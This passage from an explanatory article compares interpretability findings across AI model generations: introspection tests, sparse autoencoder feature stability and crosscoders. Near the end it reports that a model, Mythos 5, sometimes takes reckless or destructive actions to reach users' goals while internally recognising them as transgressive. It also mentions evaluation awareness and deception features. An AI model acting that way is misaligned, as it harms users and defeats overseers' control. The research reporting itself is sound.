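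A similar test in the workspace paper gave the same broad result on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but the wording mattered a lot. Telling the models not to think about a concept left it about as prominent as merely mentioning it did. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to track the width of a line of text, between 14 and 56 per cent of the top numbers in the lens were correct, depending on the phrasing. Researchers who test only one phrasing per model could mistake a difference in wording for a difference between models.

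### What post-training changes

A model's introspection results depend partly on its post-training. Lindsey measured success as the rate at which a model correctly detected injected thoughts minus its rate of false alarms. None of the base models he tested, which had not gone through post-training, scored above zero, and they often claimed to notice thoughts when none had been injected.

Anthropic had trained variants of its production models to avoid refusals, starting from the same base models. The variants of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus detected injected thoughts significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Some of the older production models were reluctant to take part in introspection exercises. A poor score for an older model may therefore reflect reluctance to take part rather than a lack of ability.

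For the same reason, a successor can give different results even if the developer changes only the post-training. Lindsey cautions that the nine models differ in many ways at once, so he can't tell whether the gaps between them come from original training, post-training or both. His results show that introspection varies between models, but they can't be used to predict the next model's score.

The workspace paper compares a base model with its post-trained version. It finds that after post-training, the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the activations while the model was still reading the user's message.

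The same paper reports a result that held from Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers asked each model to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten strongest word directions from some of its middle layers. Both models still wrote coherently but used much less language about experience, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Within the 4.5 generation, Sonnet 4.5 showed the same result, but Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed, so the test gave no clear answer for that tier.

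### Why two maps of the same model can differ

Comparing the feature maps of an old model and a new one is difficult because even two maps of the same model can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders more than once on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the autoencoders learned substantially different features (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*).

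Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects this problem. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations from small open-weight models and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. Every feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the reconstruction. The researchers looked for the best one-to-one matches using each set of directions separately. A feature counted as recovered only if both methods chose the same counterpart *k* for feature *j* and both pairs of directions were closely aligned:

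$$\cos(e_j, e'_k) > 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(d_j, d'_k) > 0.7$$

Here *e* and *d* are the encoder and decoder directions, and the prime marks the reference autoencoder. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives results for Google's Gemma-2-2B with two types of autoencoder, BatchTopK and ReLU. The BatchTopK type is related to the design OpenAI used for GPT-4. The ReLU type penalizes feature activity, as Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet did.

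| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Both methods choose the same counterpart | Feature recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The autoencoders trained on 25 to 50 million tokens often reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but recovered fewer than half of its features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature would reappear. In one moderately aligned pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its supposed counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

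Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller training runs with a large one, so these percentages don't show how well two fully trained autoencoders would agree. The models they studied are also much smaller than Claude or GPT-4. Still, recovery improved with more data for both types of autoencoder, so a developer that trains on too little data could get an unreliable list of features without noticing a problem in the reconstruction.

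Other research is more encouraging, and suggests that autoencoders may be dividing the same space into different features. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that features taken together span similar spaces, even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between training runs carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and fall within groups of directions that do recur.

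Suppose a map of an old model includes a feature for concealment and a map of its successor doesn't. The successor may have stopped representing concealment in that way, or its autoencoder may have split the concept among several features. To tell how much of the difference comes from the models, researchers would first need to know how much two maps of the old model differ. A rough correction would be

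$$\Delta = u_{\text{old,new}} - u_{\text{old,old}}$$

where *u<sub>old,new</sub>* is the share of features without a match between the two models' maps, and *u<sub>old,old</sub>* is the share without a match between two maps of the old model. If both were 50 per cent, the mismatch would be no evidence that the model had changed. Researchers would also have to match features by the text that activates them, because directions in separately trained models can't be compared directly.

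A crosscoder avoids some of this difficulty by learning one set of features for both models at once. Anthropic described this use in its October 2024 note on crosscoders. The reconstruction for model *m* has the form

$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b^{(m)} + \sum_i f_i\,W_i^{(m)}$$

Each feature has a single strength, *f<sub>i</sub>*, but a separate direction, *W<sub>i</sub><sup>(m)</sup>*, in each model. If a feature's direction is close to zero in one model, the feature belongs mainly to the other. Researchers don't have to match two separate lists of features, though another training run could divide the concepts differently.

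An autoencoder trained on one version of a model is easier to reuse on another when both versions share a base model. Anthropic's autoencoder for one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 worked about equally well on other snapshots, and OpenAI used an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model to study fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. Neither result shows that an autoencoder would still work after a developer trained a new base model from scratch.

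### What has carried over and what nobody has tested

The evidence suggests that methods and several broad claims, including those about rhyme planning and unspoken reasoning steps, carry over to successor models. It supports Amodei's concern when assessing whether a particular new model is safe. The size of an effect can change within two months, as it did for evaluation awareness, and introspection results for one model poorly predict those for another.

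Anthropic asks some of the same questions about each new model. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that Mythos 5 recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. Findings about an older model could have prompted this analysis, but Anthropic had to examine Mythos 5 itself to get the result.

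Many of the best-known findings have had no such follow-up in the eleven studies. None of the studies tests whether Claude 3 Sonnet's features for deception or dangerous content have close equivalents in later Sonnets, or whether GPT-4o's toxic persona feature has one in GPT-5. The line-breaking result has had only a partial check. Sonnet 4.5 could also break lines at the right width, and changing the count in the part of its activations that it can put into words did not change where it broke them. The experiment did not test whether Sonnet 4.5 represents the count on the same kind of curve as Claude 3.5 Haiku.
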